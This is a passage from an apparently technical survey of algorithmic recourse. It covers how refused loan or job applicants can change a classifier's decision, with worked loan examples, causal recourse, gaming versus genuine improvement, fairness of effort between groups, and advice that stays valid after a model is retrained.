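Changing one feature can also change another in a way that cancels the benefit. An applicant who waits two years to lengthen their account history also becomes two years older, and may lose as many points as they gain if the model lowers scores with age. Links like this are certain, but predicting less certain side effects, such as savings that tend to grow with income, requires a causal model.

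The program may wrongly report that a person has no recourse if the bounds are too tight, or output a change such as raising an income of $50,000 to $1 million if they are too loose. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose bounds, because an unreasonable change will still have a very high cost.

### Finding the cheapest action with an integer program

Ustun and colleagues then look for the action that solves this problem:

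minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here +1 is the favourable decision. This formulation requires the decision to change, whereas the objective of Wachter and colleagues balances distance from the original input against how far the score is from the wanted one.

For a linear classifier, a standard solver can handle the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The analyst lists the permitted changes to each feature and calculates the cost of each in advance. The program is then

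minimise Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖvⱼₖ

subject to Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ ≥ shortfall, aⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖvⱼₖ, and uⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1 for each changeable feature j

- wⱼ is the classifier's weight for feature j, and aⱼ is the change that the program chooses for it.
- aⱼₖ is the k-th permitted change to the feature, and cⱼₖ is its cost.
- vⱼₖ is 1 if the program chooses that change and 0 if it does not.
- uⱼ is 1 if the program leaves the feature alone.

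Suppose the refused loan applicant can't raise their income, but can pay off up to 3 of debt and save up to 4 more, in whole thousands of euros. Each thousand adds 0.10 points, so the two amounts must add up to at least 5. With the MADs used earlier (5 for debt and 4 for savings), these are the cheapest of the 20 possible combinations that bring approval:

| Debt paid off | Extra savings | Cost |
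|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3/5 + 2/4 = 1.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/5 + 3/4 = 1.15 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 + 4/4 = 1.20 |

Ten features with 20 options each would give about 10 trillion combinations. The solver avoids checking them all by dividing them into groups and discarding any group that cannot contain a better solution than the best found so far. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the solver found the easiest action, or proved that none existed, in less than 0.1 seconds. To offer a choice of actions, their program can exclude the combination of features it just changed and solve again.

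Now suppose the applicant can't pay off any debt either. Saving 4 more raises the score by 0.4 points, from −0.5 to −0.1, so the lender still refuses the loan. The solver proves that no action in the set would work. A gradient search that finds nothing doesn't prove this, because it can miss a solution that exists.

When a linear model's features can change independently, a person can check without a solver whether recourse exists. They add up the largest gain that each feature allows and compare the total with the shortfall. Linked features make the check harder, because the best change to one feature may rule out the best change to another.

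### Fixed predictions and reachable sets

A prediction is fixed if no action in the person's action set would change it. Kothari and colleagues point out that this can be desirable, for example when it stops people from evading a filter for harmful posts with superficial edits. In lending, a fixed refusal shuts the applicant out for as long as the lender keeps the model. The lender also never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it cannot detect a mistaken refusal from its own data.

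To find fixed predictions in any type of model, Kothari and colleagues list a person's reachable set, which contains every profile the person could attain:

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

A solver finds the smallest possible action, adds the resulting profile to the list, excludes that action and repeats until no actions remain. The program then runs the model on each profile. Any approval proves that the person has recourse. Because the list is complete, refusal of every profile proves that no possible action can change the prediction.

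The applicant who can save at most 4 more has five reachable profiles, with savings of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The linear loan model rejects all five, while the lender's small decision tree approves the one with savings of 6. The reachable profiles are the same for both models, but the applicant has recourse only if the lender uses the tree.

Kothari and colleagues applied the method to three credit datasets, using only constraints that hold for everyone. These are the percentages of refused applicants whose predictions were fixed:

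| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2 | 31.3 | 22.3 |
| German Credit | 7.4 | 28.6 | 7.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6 | 0.2 | 16.5 |

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, report the same figures for logistic regression and random forests, but different ones for XGBoost. Their XGBoost models gave fixed predictions to 53.1, 11.8 and 11.5 per cent of refused applicants on the three datasets. Differences in how the two teams tuned XGBoost may explain the discrepancy. Either way, a lender cannot infer from the type of model how many applicants will have no recourse.

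Real applicants face further obstacles, such as illness or caring duties, so the true shares for these models are probably higher. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such an audit to flag harmful models, but never to certify a model as safe. The method works only with features that have a limited number of values, so they first divided continuous features into categories, and the figures are for models trained on those simplified data.

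An audit that ignores links between features misses most of the fixed predictions on HELOC. With simple constraints alone, the integer program found an apparent solution for about 99 per cent of the people refused by logistic regression, although 22.2 per cent had no recourse. On the same dataset, DiCE proposed an impossible action to 42.1 per cent of the people refused by XGBoost. It found no action for another 42.7 per cent, about half of whom had recourse.

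A lender can sometimes easily reduce the number of fixed predictions. In Kothari and colleagues' HELOC test, the random forest and XGBoost both had an AUC of about 0.78, so choosing XGBoost would have given more people recourse without lowering performance. In a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest recording only recent defaults, so that an old default eventually stops counting against a person.

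### Checking whole groups of people

An audit of past applicants can miss fixed predictions that future applicants will receive. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, therefore check every possible person within a region, which is a range of feature values. They call a region confined if everyone in it has a fixed prediction, and responsive if everyone in it has recourse.

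If the only change applicants can make is to save up to 4 more, nobody with an income of at most 40, debt of at least 12 and savings of at most 2 can get the loan. Even the best-placed applicant in this group, who has exactly those three values, only reaches a score of −0.1 by saving 4 more.

For larger problems, Lawless and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, which states that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when multiplying them by some non-negative numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction. For the loan applicant, extra savings s must satisfy 0.10s ≥ 0.5 and s ≤ 4. Multiplying the first inequality by 10 gives s ≥ 5, which contradicts the second. Their program searches for the largest region in which such multipliers exist. It took less than 5 seconds on average, but it works only for linear classifiers.

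The study divided the HELOC data into 155 groups of people who shared the same unchangeable characteristics. A check of the training cases suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6 per cent of the groups, but the true figure was only 54.2 per cent. Some of the people without recourse whom the check missed may be hypothetical, since the study's method also considers combinations of features that no real applicant may have.

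The program needs the model and a description of the features, but no personal data. Lawless and colleagues used it to audit a published scoring system for sentencing in Pennsylvania. The system has 37 features and classes offenders as low-risk if they score under 5 points. They held age and gender fixed and let everything else vary, including criminal history. The program found two confined regions, one of which was men aged 21 to 25. A man of that age could not be classed as low-risk even with the most favourable criminal record.

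### Responsiveness scores

Proving that some action would work does not show a person which features to concentrate on. Cheon and colleagues propose a responsiveness score for each feature, the share of the person's possible actions on that feature that would bring the wanted decision:

μⱼ(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = wanted decision | a ∈ Aⱼ(x))

Here Aⱼ(x) contains the possible actions on feature j alone, and any changes that necessarily follow from them. If the loan applicant can pay off any whole number of thousands from 1 to 12, the eight amounts from 5 to 12 bring approval, so debt scores 8/12, or 0.67. Savings score 0 if they can rise by at most 4, but would score 0.6 if they could rise by up to 10.

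The score depends on the bounds and treats every possible action as equally likely, even though paying off 12,000 euros is much harder than paying off 1,000. A high score therefore does not mean that a feature is easy to change. A score of 0 is more informative because it means that changing the feature alone cannot help.

If every feature scores 0, the person either has a fixed prediction or has to change several features together. Of the people refused by logistic regression on HELOC, 41.0 per cent could get approval by changing one feature, 36.8 per cent had to change at least two, and the remaining 22.2 per cent had no recourse.

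Cheon and colleagues compared these results with explanations that list the four features with the largest attributions. They used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model near the person's case. In the same HELOC test, 77.3 per cent of the SHAP lists and 92.7 per cent of the LIME lists contained no feature that could change the decision by itself. For 59 per cent of the applicants, no such feature existed, because they had no recourse or needed to change several features together. Among the remaining applicants, the SHAP list included such a feature for only about 55 per cent, and the LIME list for about 18 per cent.

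Naming a responsive feature may not be enough either. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant assessed by an XGBoost model who was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 per cent, rejected them at 55 per cent, and approved them again below about 50 per cent. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. An explanation that just listed "credit utilisation" for the first applicant or "income" for the second would have misled them.

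These examples come from a test with continuous features, for which the program sampled 500 possible actions per feature instead of listing them all. If none of the 500 works, we can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the possible actions would, whereas checking a complete list could prove that none would.

### Where the costs come from

The integer program returns the cheapest action, so its advice depends on the cost function. Ustun and colleagues base costs on percentiles, the share of the population with a lower value. If Qⱼ(x) is the percentile of a value x of feature j, their first cost function is the largest shift in any feature:

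cost(a; x) = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

A lowest cost of 0.25 means the person has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. A second cost function adds up the terms log[(1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ)) / (1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ))] to reflect the idea that improvements become harder near the top. The printed formula gives negative costs for increases, so it presumably needs the opposite sign. With that correction, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile has a cost of 0.69, compared with 0.11 for moving from the 50th to the 55th.

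Both functions measure how far an action moves someone within the population, which may differ greatly from how hard the action is for that person. With the MADs used earlier, the single change with the lowest score for the loan applicant is earning 10 more, at 0.67. If the applicant cares for a relative and finds extra earnings three times as hard as the formula implies, that score rises to 2.0, and paying off 5 of debt is easier, at 1.0.

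Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, allow for such differences in two ways. Hard constraints remove the features that a particular person cannot change, and soft constraints give the remaining features personal weights:

costᵤ(a; x) = Σᵢ wᵤ,ᵢ × costᵢ(a; x)

where wᵤ,ᵢ is the difficulty of changing feature i for person u. They tested the effects on partly synthetic loan data with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Each simulated person could change all four or a random selection of them. An exhaustive search accepted only plausible profiles, while a trained generator merely favoured them.

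| Features a person could change | Valid, search | Average cost, search | Valid, generator | Plausible, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The search found a plausible route to approval for nearly everyone who could change all four features, but for only about half of those who could change two. With fewer features to change, the generator still found changes that the model accepted, but the resulting profiles were less realistic. The average effort required rose only slightly, partly because the average leaves out people for whom the search found nothing, so a lender that looked only at this average would miss most of the harm.

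Soft constraints did less harm. When the search used personal weights that rose steadily with the difficulty of a change, it still succeeded for 95.9 per cent of people, and the share told to change their least-preferred feature fell from 61 to 44 per cent. With the generator, the share told to do so fell from 85 to 3 per cent, but the proportion of plausible profiles also fell, from 88.6 to 53.2 per cent.

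Budde and colleagues drew the preferences at random because they had no representative data on what real people can change. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive recourse is to personal limits, but not how many real borrowers have only one or two options.

### Unequal costs between groups

A lender can approve the same share of two groups while making a refusal much harder to reverse for one of them. Suppose it approves 60 of 100 applicants in each group. Refused applicants fall short by an average of 0.2 points in the first group and 0.5 points in the second. Under the loan formula, those in the first group would have to pay off an average of 2,000 euros of debt, and those in the second an average of 5,000 euros.

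Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, call this masked inequality. They measure it as the difference in average effort between the refused members of the two groups:

Δ = |(1/n₀) Σ c*(xᵢ) − (1/n₁) Σ c*(xᵢ)|

The first sum covers the n₀ refused applicants in one group and the second covers the n₁ in the other. The term c*(xᵢ) is the lowest cost at which applicant i could get approval.

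On real mortgage data, Fang and colleagues found that refused women needed more effort than refused men to get approved, even when the model met standard fairness criteria, which compare decisions or error rates. To reduce the gap, they added λΔ to the training loss, where λ sets the importance of equal effort. This cut the gap by more than half with modest changes in predictive performance. A version that accounted for the side effects of actions on other features cut it by over 90 per cent, but reduced performance more and raised expected credit losses. In both versions, the lender's risk-adjusted return on capital fell but stayed positive.

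Fang and colleagues respond to an effort gap by looking for a model that narrows it without giving up much accuracy. They do not treat the gap as proof of unfairness, because one group's refused applicants may be further from approval for reasons that affect repayment.

The gap can shrink without anyone being better off. Suppose ten refused women need an average effort of 5, and a new model also refuses ten women who need an effort of 1. The women's average falls to 3, but the first ten have gained nothing and the other ten have lost their loans. The lender could also close the gap by making approval harder for men. An auditor therefore needs to check each group's approval rate and average effort as well as the gap.

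The measure also uses the same cost function for everyone. In the logistic regression that Fang and colleagues trained, a person's effort is their shortfall divided by the same number for all applicants, unless limits on the possible actions interfere. The gap therefore reflects differences in shortfall but not differences in what people can change.

Budde and colleagues simulated such a difference by assigning race labels at random, so race was unrelated to income or any other feature. Everyone could change two features, but most of the white group had profiles favouring income and savings, while nearly all of the non-white group had profiles favouring loan amount and duration. Gaps in cost and plausibility appeared between the groups, and non-white women were worst affected. The simulation shows how these gaps can arise, but their size depends on the invented profiles.

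Removing a protected characteristic from the model does not guarantee that recourse is equally difficult for everyone. Ustun and colleagues trained a classifier on German Credit without gender, and the difficulty of recourse still differed between men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk. Gaps in the training data can also make recourse harder. In another experiment, they trained one model on borrowers of all ages and another without anyone under 35, then set both to approve 10 per cent of applicants. To get approval, the median young adult had to shift some feature by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and at least 66 under the second.

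## What an action causes: causal recourse, gaming and improvement

Action sets leave out side effects that are likely but not certain, such as higher savings after a pay rise. The counterfactual "with an income of 50 the lender would have approved the loan" leaves them out too, since it describes someone who earns 50 and still has savings of 2. If the refused applicant got a pay rise to 50, their savings would probably rise as well.

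Even so, Huang and Grote (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that researchers rely almost exclusively on counterfactuals for recourse advice. In their example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. But an internship can also bring a reference or delay a degree, and these may affect the screening model's output.

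In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues give the example of a farming team that wants a better rice harvest. A counterfactual might recommend a field at a higher altitude, with everything else unchanged. But if every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, the move may not improve the predicted harvest.

### Interventions and the three-step calculation

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and an unobserved factor. Budde and colleagues suggest thinking of the unobserved factor as the variation that the known causes leave unexplained. Suppose that for the lender's customers, in thousands of euros,

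savings = 0.2 × income + u

and that no other feature affects another. Here u stands for everything else that influences savings, such as rent or spending habits.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. For example, do(income = 50) replaces the equation for income with the constant 50. Intervening on a variable differs from observing its value. Customers with savings of 7 tend to earn more than customers with savings of 2, but do(savings = 7) doesn't raise anyone's income, because savings do not cause income in this model.

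To predict what an action would do for one particular person, a program goes through three steps. For the refused applicant, who has an income of 40, debt of 12 and savings of 2, and a pay rise of 7.14, they are:

1. Infer the unobserved factor. Since 2 = 0.2 × 40 + u, u is −6. The applicant has saved 6 less than the formula gives for u = 0.
2. Apply the action by setting income to 47.14.
3. Recompute the other variables with the same u. Savings become 0.2 × 47.14 − 6 = 3.43, and the score becomes 0.

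The lender therefore approves the loan after a pay rise of 7.14 thousand rather than 10 thousand. Each additional thousand of income adds 0.05 points directly and another 0.02 through savings, so the applicant gains the 0.5 points needed after a rise of 0.5 / 0.07 = 7.14 thousand.

A search for the closest counterfactual would not have found this solution. With the MADs used earlier (15 for income and 4 for savings), the new profile is at a distance of 7.14/15 + 1.43/4 = 0.83 from the original, compared with 0.67 for the profile that changes only income. The new profile is further away but takes less effort to reach, because the change in savings follows from the change in income.

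When the unobserved factor is simply added on, as it is here, the third step has a general formula. A variable that the person does not act on changes from x to

x + f(new values of its causes) − f(old values of its causes)

where f is the variable's equation without the unobserved factor. Karimi and colleagues also allow additive interventions, which add to a variable without switching off its usual causes. If the applicant's family gave them 4 and their income rose by 3, their savings would rise by 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6. Setting savings to 6 with the do-operator would leave out the last 0.6.

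### Advice that fails when the applicant follows it

The counterfactual "with debt of 7 the lender would have approved" suggests paying off 5,000 euros. Suppose the applicant starts by using the 2,000 euros in their savings account. Debt falls from 12 to 10, which adds 0.2 points to the score, but savings fall from 2 to 0, which subtracts 0.2 points, so the score stays at −0.5.

The counterfactual is still true, because it describes someone with debt of 7 and savings of 2. If a relative paid off 5,000 euros of the applicant's debt, the lender would approve the loan. "Reduce your debt" is therefore incomplete advice, because its effect depends on where the money comes from. In a similar example from Karimi and colleagues, finding a better-paid job changes both a person's income and their length of employment.

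They prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the intended profile only if the changed features don't affect any others. Otherwise, the person must also keep the affected features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible.

### Causal recourse

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the intervention that takes the least effort instead of the closest profile. One example from their test on German Credit was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The ordinary method's recommendation was to wait six years, while the causal method's was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, the causal recommendation took 42 per cent less effort.

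For 50 refused people, the ordinary method's actions required on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal method's with logistic regression, and 65 per cent more with a decision tree. These differences depend on the causal equations, which Karimi and colleagues estimated by fitting linear regressions to the data. They did not check whether the equations correctly predicted what would happen to real borrowers.

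The first version of causal recourse required the prediction to change with certainty. Later versions require only a minimum probability, because the effects of an action are uncertain. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, set out the definitions side by side:

| Method | What it looks for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Cheapest new profile x′ | L̂(x′) = 1 |
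| Causal recourse | Cheapest action a | P(L̂(Xᵖ) = 1 given x, do(a)) ≥ t |
| Improvement-focused recourse | Cheapest action a | P(Lᵖ = 1 given x, do(a)) ≥ t |

Here x is the person's current profile and Xᵖ is their profile after the action. L̂ is the model's decision, where 1 means acceptance. Lᵖ is 1 if the person is actually qualified after the action, for example because they would repay the loan. The advice-giver chooses the probability t.

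### Gaming and improvement

Causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse differ only in whether the action must change the model's decision or the person's actual qualification. König and colleagues illustrate this with a company that uses a model to select software engineers for interviews. In past data, qualified applicants often had a master's degree in software engineering or were very active on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code.

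A rejected applicant could take a master's degree, which would make them more qualified by teaching them software engineering. They could instead install a tool that automatically submits small code changes, called commits, to GitHub every day. Skilled programmers tend to make many commits, but this activity is an effect of their skill rather than a cause of it, so automating it would not make the applicant more qualified.

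Gaming changes the prediction without changing the outcome the model is meant to predict, while improvement changes the outcome itself. Causal recourse can recommend gaming even when its causal model is perfect, because automated commits do cause the model to accept the applicant. They also take much less effort than a degree, so a search for the action requiring the least effort will select them over a degree.

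*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) introduced improvement-focused recourse and compared it with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In a simulation of the hiring problem, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, and almost none of the applicants became qualified. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining work experience. It reliably led to improvement, but its recommendations required more effort.

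In another simulation, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. Still, only about half of the people who followed causal recourse became qualified, because the recommended actions were chosen to raise their predicted probability to just over 50 per cent. Ruling out gaming therefore doesn't ensure that most people who follow the advice will succeed at the job or repay the loan.

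König and colleagues argue that gaming is a poor basis for recourse, even though an applicant may reasonably prefer it because it takes less effort. If an employer promises to accept people who follow such advice, it will have to hire unqualified applicants. If it makes no promise, applicants may waste their effort, since a retrained model may stop counting commits. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when the model serves a morally questionable purpose.

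The employer could also make the model rely less on features that are easy to fake, but this may reduce accuracy because those features are often highly predictive. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes designing the model and the recourse advice together. It reports that such causal recourse substantially reduces the incentive to game the model while improving predictions.

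### From improvement to acceptance

A person who becomes qualified still needs the model to recognise it. König and colleagues show that the probability of acceptance, η, satisfies

η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

where γ is the probability that the action makes the person qualified and t is now the model's decision threshold. The result assumes a model whose average score after the action equals γ. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so the average cannot exceed η + (1 − η)t. Setting this to at least γ and solving for η gives the inequality.

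With a threshold of 0.5, an action that has a 95 per cent probability of making the person qualified has at least a 90 per cent probability of getting them accepted. If the probability of becoming qualified is only 75 per cent, the guaranteed minimum probability of acceptance falls to 50 per cent.

The average score equals γ for an ideal predictor when the advice is based on subgroup averages, the actions change only causes of the outcome, and no hidden factor distorts the estimates. Advice tailored to one individual requires a second predictor that also uses the person's earlier profile and the action they took. In the experiments, the original predictor also reliably accepted people given tailored advice, although the theory does not guarantee this.

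### Individual and subgroup estimates

The three-step calculation estimates the result for the individual applicant because it keeps their own unobserved factor, but it requires the full equations. A less demanding approach needs only the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The program finds people who match the applicant on every feature the action does not affect, and estimates the average result of the action for that subgroup.

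The subgroup estimate can be badly wrong for someone unusual. Suppose u averages 0 among the lender's customers. To predict the effect of a pay rise, the program cannot match people on savings, because savings would change with pay. It therefore uses the average savings for someone with an income of 40, which is 8. With debt of 12, this gives a score of 0.1. The program would predict approval after even a tiny pay rise, although the applicant needs a rise of 7.14 if u stays at −6.

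Which estimate is better depends on what the unobserved factor represents. If u is −6 because the applicant has high rent, it will probably be the same next year, and the individual estimate is appropriate. If u is −6 because of an unusual repair bill, the applicant's savings may recover on their own. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) recommends individual estimates when unobserved factors are stable and subgroup estimates when they may change between applications. One model can use both, with a separate choice for each causal link.

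*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) allows unobserved factors to vary after the action and sets out conditions under which their distribution stays the same. It estimates the action's effects by combining ordinary data with data on people who have acted on recourse advice. A lender could use this approach only after following up enough of these people.

### When the equations are wrong

Even an ideal experiment may not show what an action would do for one person. Suppose half of the people who take a training course get a pay rise, and so do half of those who don't. The course may make no difference to anyone. Or it may reverse everyone's result, so that the people who get a rise with it are exactly those who would not have got one without it. A randomised trial would give the same figures in both cases. But for someone who skipped the course and got no rise, taking it would have changed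 nothing in the first case and led to a rise in the second.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, in general, no amount or type of data can guarantee recourse for an individual unless the true equations are known or the action changes only features that do not affect any others.

They then measured how often recommendations worked in a simulated loan problem with seven variables, including education, income, savings and loan amount. Because they had written the true equations themselves, they could check the result of every action. These are the percentages of recommendations that led to approval:

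| Causal model used for the advice | Linear classifier | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fitted linear equations | 19 | 80 | 94 |
| Fitted flexible curves | 41 | 87 | 92 |
| Distribution over possible curves | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Subgroup averages from a neural network | 94 | 95 | 100 |

With fitted linear equations and a linear classifier, 81 per cent of the recommendations failed. The recommended actions were almost as large as the correct ones, at 15.4 compared with 15.8 on the study's scale. The search stops at the smallest action predicted to cross the threshold, so even a small error in the prediction can leave the person below it. For the random forest, the program tried only ten values per feature and usually overshot the threshold, which may explain why wrong equations did less harm there.

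The method in the fourth row considers many curves that could fit the data and gives each a probability. It accepts an action only if the classifier's expected score is at least

0.5 + k × (standard deviation of the score)

In this test k was 2.5, so a standard deviation of 0.04 would require an expected score of 0.6. The extra margin raised the cost for the linear classifier from 15.8 to 18.0. The subgroup method in the last row had a cost of 23.7 because its actions have to work for a whole group.

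Both methods received the correct causal graph. The first also assumes that unobserved factors are additive and follow a normal distribution. In a smaller simulation that violated this assumption, the first method succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the subgroup method succeeded every time.

### When the causal graph is uncertain

Observational data often fit several causal graphs equally well. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives a mortgage example in which the data fit both a graph where savings reduce debt and one where debt prevents people from saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder action that directly changes both savings and debt works under both.

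With the loan classifier, if each additional 1,000 euros of savings reduced debt by 500 euros, the applicant would need to save only 3,333 euros more to be approved. If debt affected savings but savings did not affect debt, saving that amount would add just 0.33 points and the lender would still refuse. Saving 5,000 euros more would work in either case, but would take one and a half times the effort.

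Li and colleagues search for the cheapest action that works under every graph compatible with the data. A relaxed version allows the action to fail under some of them. In a simulation with 20 variables and 20 possible graphs, the relaxed version required success under only 16:

| Requirement | People offered an action, out of 1,000 | Actions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
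| At least 16 graphs | 436 | 184 |

The relaxed version advised more people but helped fewer, because the correct graph could be among the four graphs it ignored. All 436 of its actions passed a second check against the fitted models, yet more than half failed. The strict version was much more reliable, but about a quarter of its actions also failed, and it found no action to recommend to 659 people.

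In simulated loan applications, the strict version could offer an action to 94 per cent of applicants when they could choose to save more, and nearly all of these actions worked. When applicants could not change their savings directly, it could offer an action to only 20 per cent with four candidate graphs and 2 per cent with eight.

### Hidden common causes

All these methods assume that the data contain every important common cause of the features. Suppose a permanent job raises people's income and also makes it easier for them to save, but the lender does not record the type of job. In the lender's data, savings will then rise with income by more than income itself causes. The lender may estimate that each extra 1,000 euros of income adds 200 to savings when the true effect is only 100. A pay rise of 7.14, which would be enough if the estimate were right, would leave the applicant with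 a score of −0.07. They would actually need a rise of 8.33.

Statisticians call this confounding. Neither Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how much it reduces the success of recourse. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest using experiments, limiting advice to effects that can still be estimated, or working with a range of possible effects. For instance, if the true effect of income on savings is between 0 and 0.2, the pay rise needed is between 7.14 and 10. A rise of 10 would be enough anywhere in that range, although it may be more than necessary.

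### Whether advice can avoid causal assumptions

Organisations seldom know the causal model behind a real decision. König and colleagues acknowledge that even causal graphs are rarely available and that hidden common causes are hard to rule out. Improvement-focused recourse requires even more knowledge, because its model must also include the outcome. An employer, for example, would have to define "qualified" and establish what makes people qualified.

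In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues accept this criticism of causal recourse but reply that it applies to every method that recommends actions. Advice taken straight from a counterfactual also relies on a causal model, in which features do not affect each other or people can hold them fixed without effort. For the loan applicant, this means assuming that a pay rise adds nothing to savings and that repaying debt takes nothing from them.

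The reply shows that a method without a causal model still makes a causal assumption, but not that an estimated model gives better advice than assuming independence. In the loan example, assuming independence overstates the pay rise needed, so the applicant makes more effort than necessary but is still approved, while a confounded estimate leads to another refusal. When the applicant repays debt from savings, the independence assumption fails instead. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues left non-causal methods out of their experiments because it was unclear how to treat features that an action would change indirectly, so their success rates do not show which approach gives better advice.

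A counterfactual needs no causal assumptions if the lender presents it only as a fact about its classifier. Karimi and colleagues found in their survey that most work on recourse produces explanations of this kind rather than recommended actions. A lender giving such an explanation could tell the refused applicant that debt of 7 would have been low enough with income and savings unchanged, and warn them that repaying debt from savings would not raise their score.

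## Whether the advice still holds when the person reapplies

Earning 10,000 euros more may take the refused applicant a year or longer, and by then the lender may have replaced its classifier. Suppose retraining on newer data moves the constant in the loan formula from −1.5 to −1.6. With an income of 50, debt of 12 and savings of 2, the applicant scores −0.1, so the lender refuses the loan again. An income rise of 12 instead of 10 would have been enough under both formulas.

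Advice that asks for the smallest possible change is fragile because it takes the applicant only as far as the decision boundary. Retraining can move the boundary past them. The lender may also switch to a different, equally accurate model, or the applicant may narrowly miss the target. If many people follow the advice, they may also change the data on which the lender retrains.

### Retraining on new data

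Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed a method called ROAR that prepares for a whole set of possible future classifiers. It looks for the profile x″ with the lowest value of

max { ℓ(f_(w+δ)(x″), 1) : δ ∈ Δ } + λ × c(x, x″)

- w is the list of the current classifier's weights, and δ is a change to them.
- Δ is the set of changes that the advice should withstand, for example all those that move each weight by at most 0.1.
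- ℓ is a loss that gets smaller as the changed classifier comes closer to approving x″.
- c(x, x″) is the cost of getting from the person's real profile x to x″, and λ sets how much cost counts.

The program starts from the person's real details and finds the change δ that does most to prevent approval. It then holds δ fixed, moves x″ a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and finds the worst δ again. It repeats these steps until the objective stops improving. For a neural network, the program first fits a linear model near the person's case and uses that model.

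In the loan example, suppose each weight and the constant can move by 0.001. The worst case for the applicant is

score = 0.049 × income − 0.101 × debt + 0.099 × savings − 1.501

Under this formula the applicant is 0.555 points short instead of 0.5. These are the smallest single changes that bring approval:

| Change | Current formula | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in income | 10 | 11.3 |
| Debt paid off | 5 | 5.5 |
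| Extra savings | 5 | 5.6 |

ROAR does not guarantee that its advice will still work under the worst-case change to the model, because its objective also penalizes the effort the advice requires. If λ, the weight on that penalty, is too large, ROAR will recommend a profile that the worst-case model rejects.

It is also pessimistic to assume that every weight will move against the applicant at once. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) instead limits the total size of the change. If the weights in the loan formula could change by at most 0.001 in total, the worst case would be for the whole change to fall on the weight for income, and an income rise of 11.0 would be enough.

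A lender often knows something about its own plans, such as whether it intends to tighten its lending policy. Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, use such a forecast in a method that later work calls LARR. Suppose the constant could end up anywhere between −1.7 and −1.3, and the lender expects −1.6. Worst-case advice asks for 14 more income, while advice that trusts the forecast asks for 12. LARR minimises

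β × R + (1 − β) × C

where R is the extra price of the advice in the worst case, compared with the best worst-case advice, and C is its extra price if the forecast is right, compared with the best advice for the forecast model. Price here combines cost with the loss from missing approval. With β at 1 the program ignores the forecast, and with β at 0 it trusts the forecast completely.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR by computing advice for a classifier trained on one dataset, then checking that advice on a classifier trained on a changed version. The changed version of German Credit had corrected coding errors, the small-business loans came from different years, and the student records came from two Portuguese schools. The table gives the results for logistic regression. Cost is the sum of the absolute changes in the features.

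| Data | Still valid: Wachter search | Still valid: integer program | Still valid: ROAR | Cost: Wachter search | Cost: integer program | Cost: ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 54% | 53% | 94% | 1.02 | 0.85 | 3.13 |
| Small-business loans | 31% | 16% | 98% | 3.57 | 1.50 | 3.14 |
| Student records | 29% | 43% | 67% | 8.37 | 5.29 | 10.88 |

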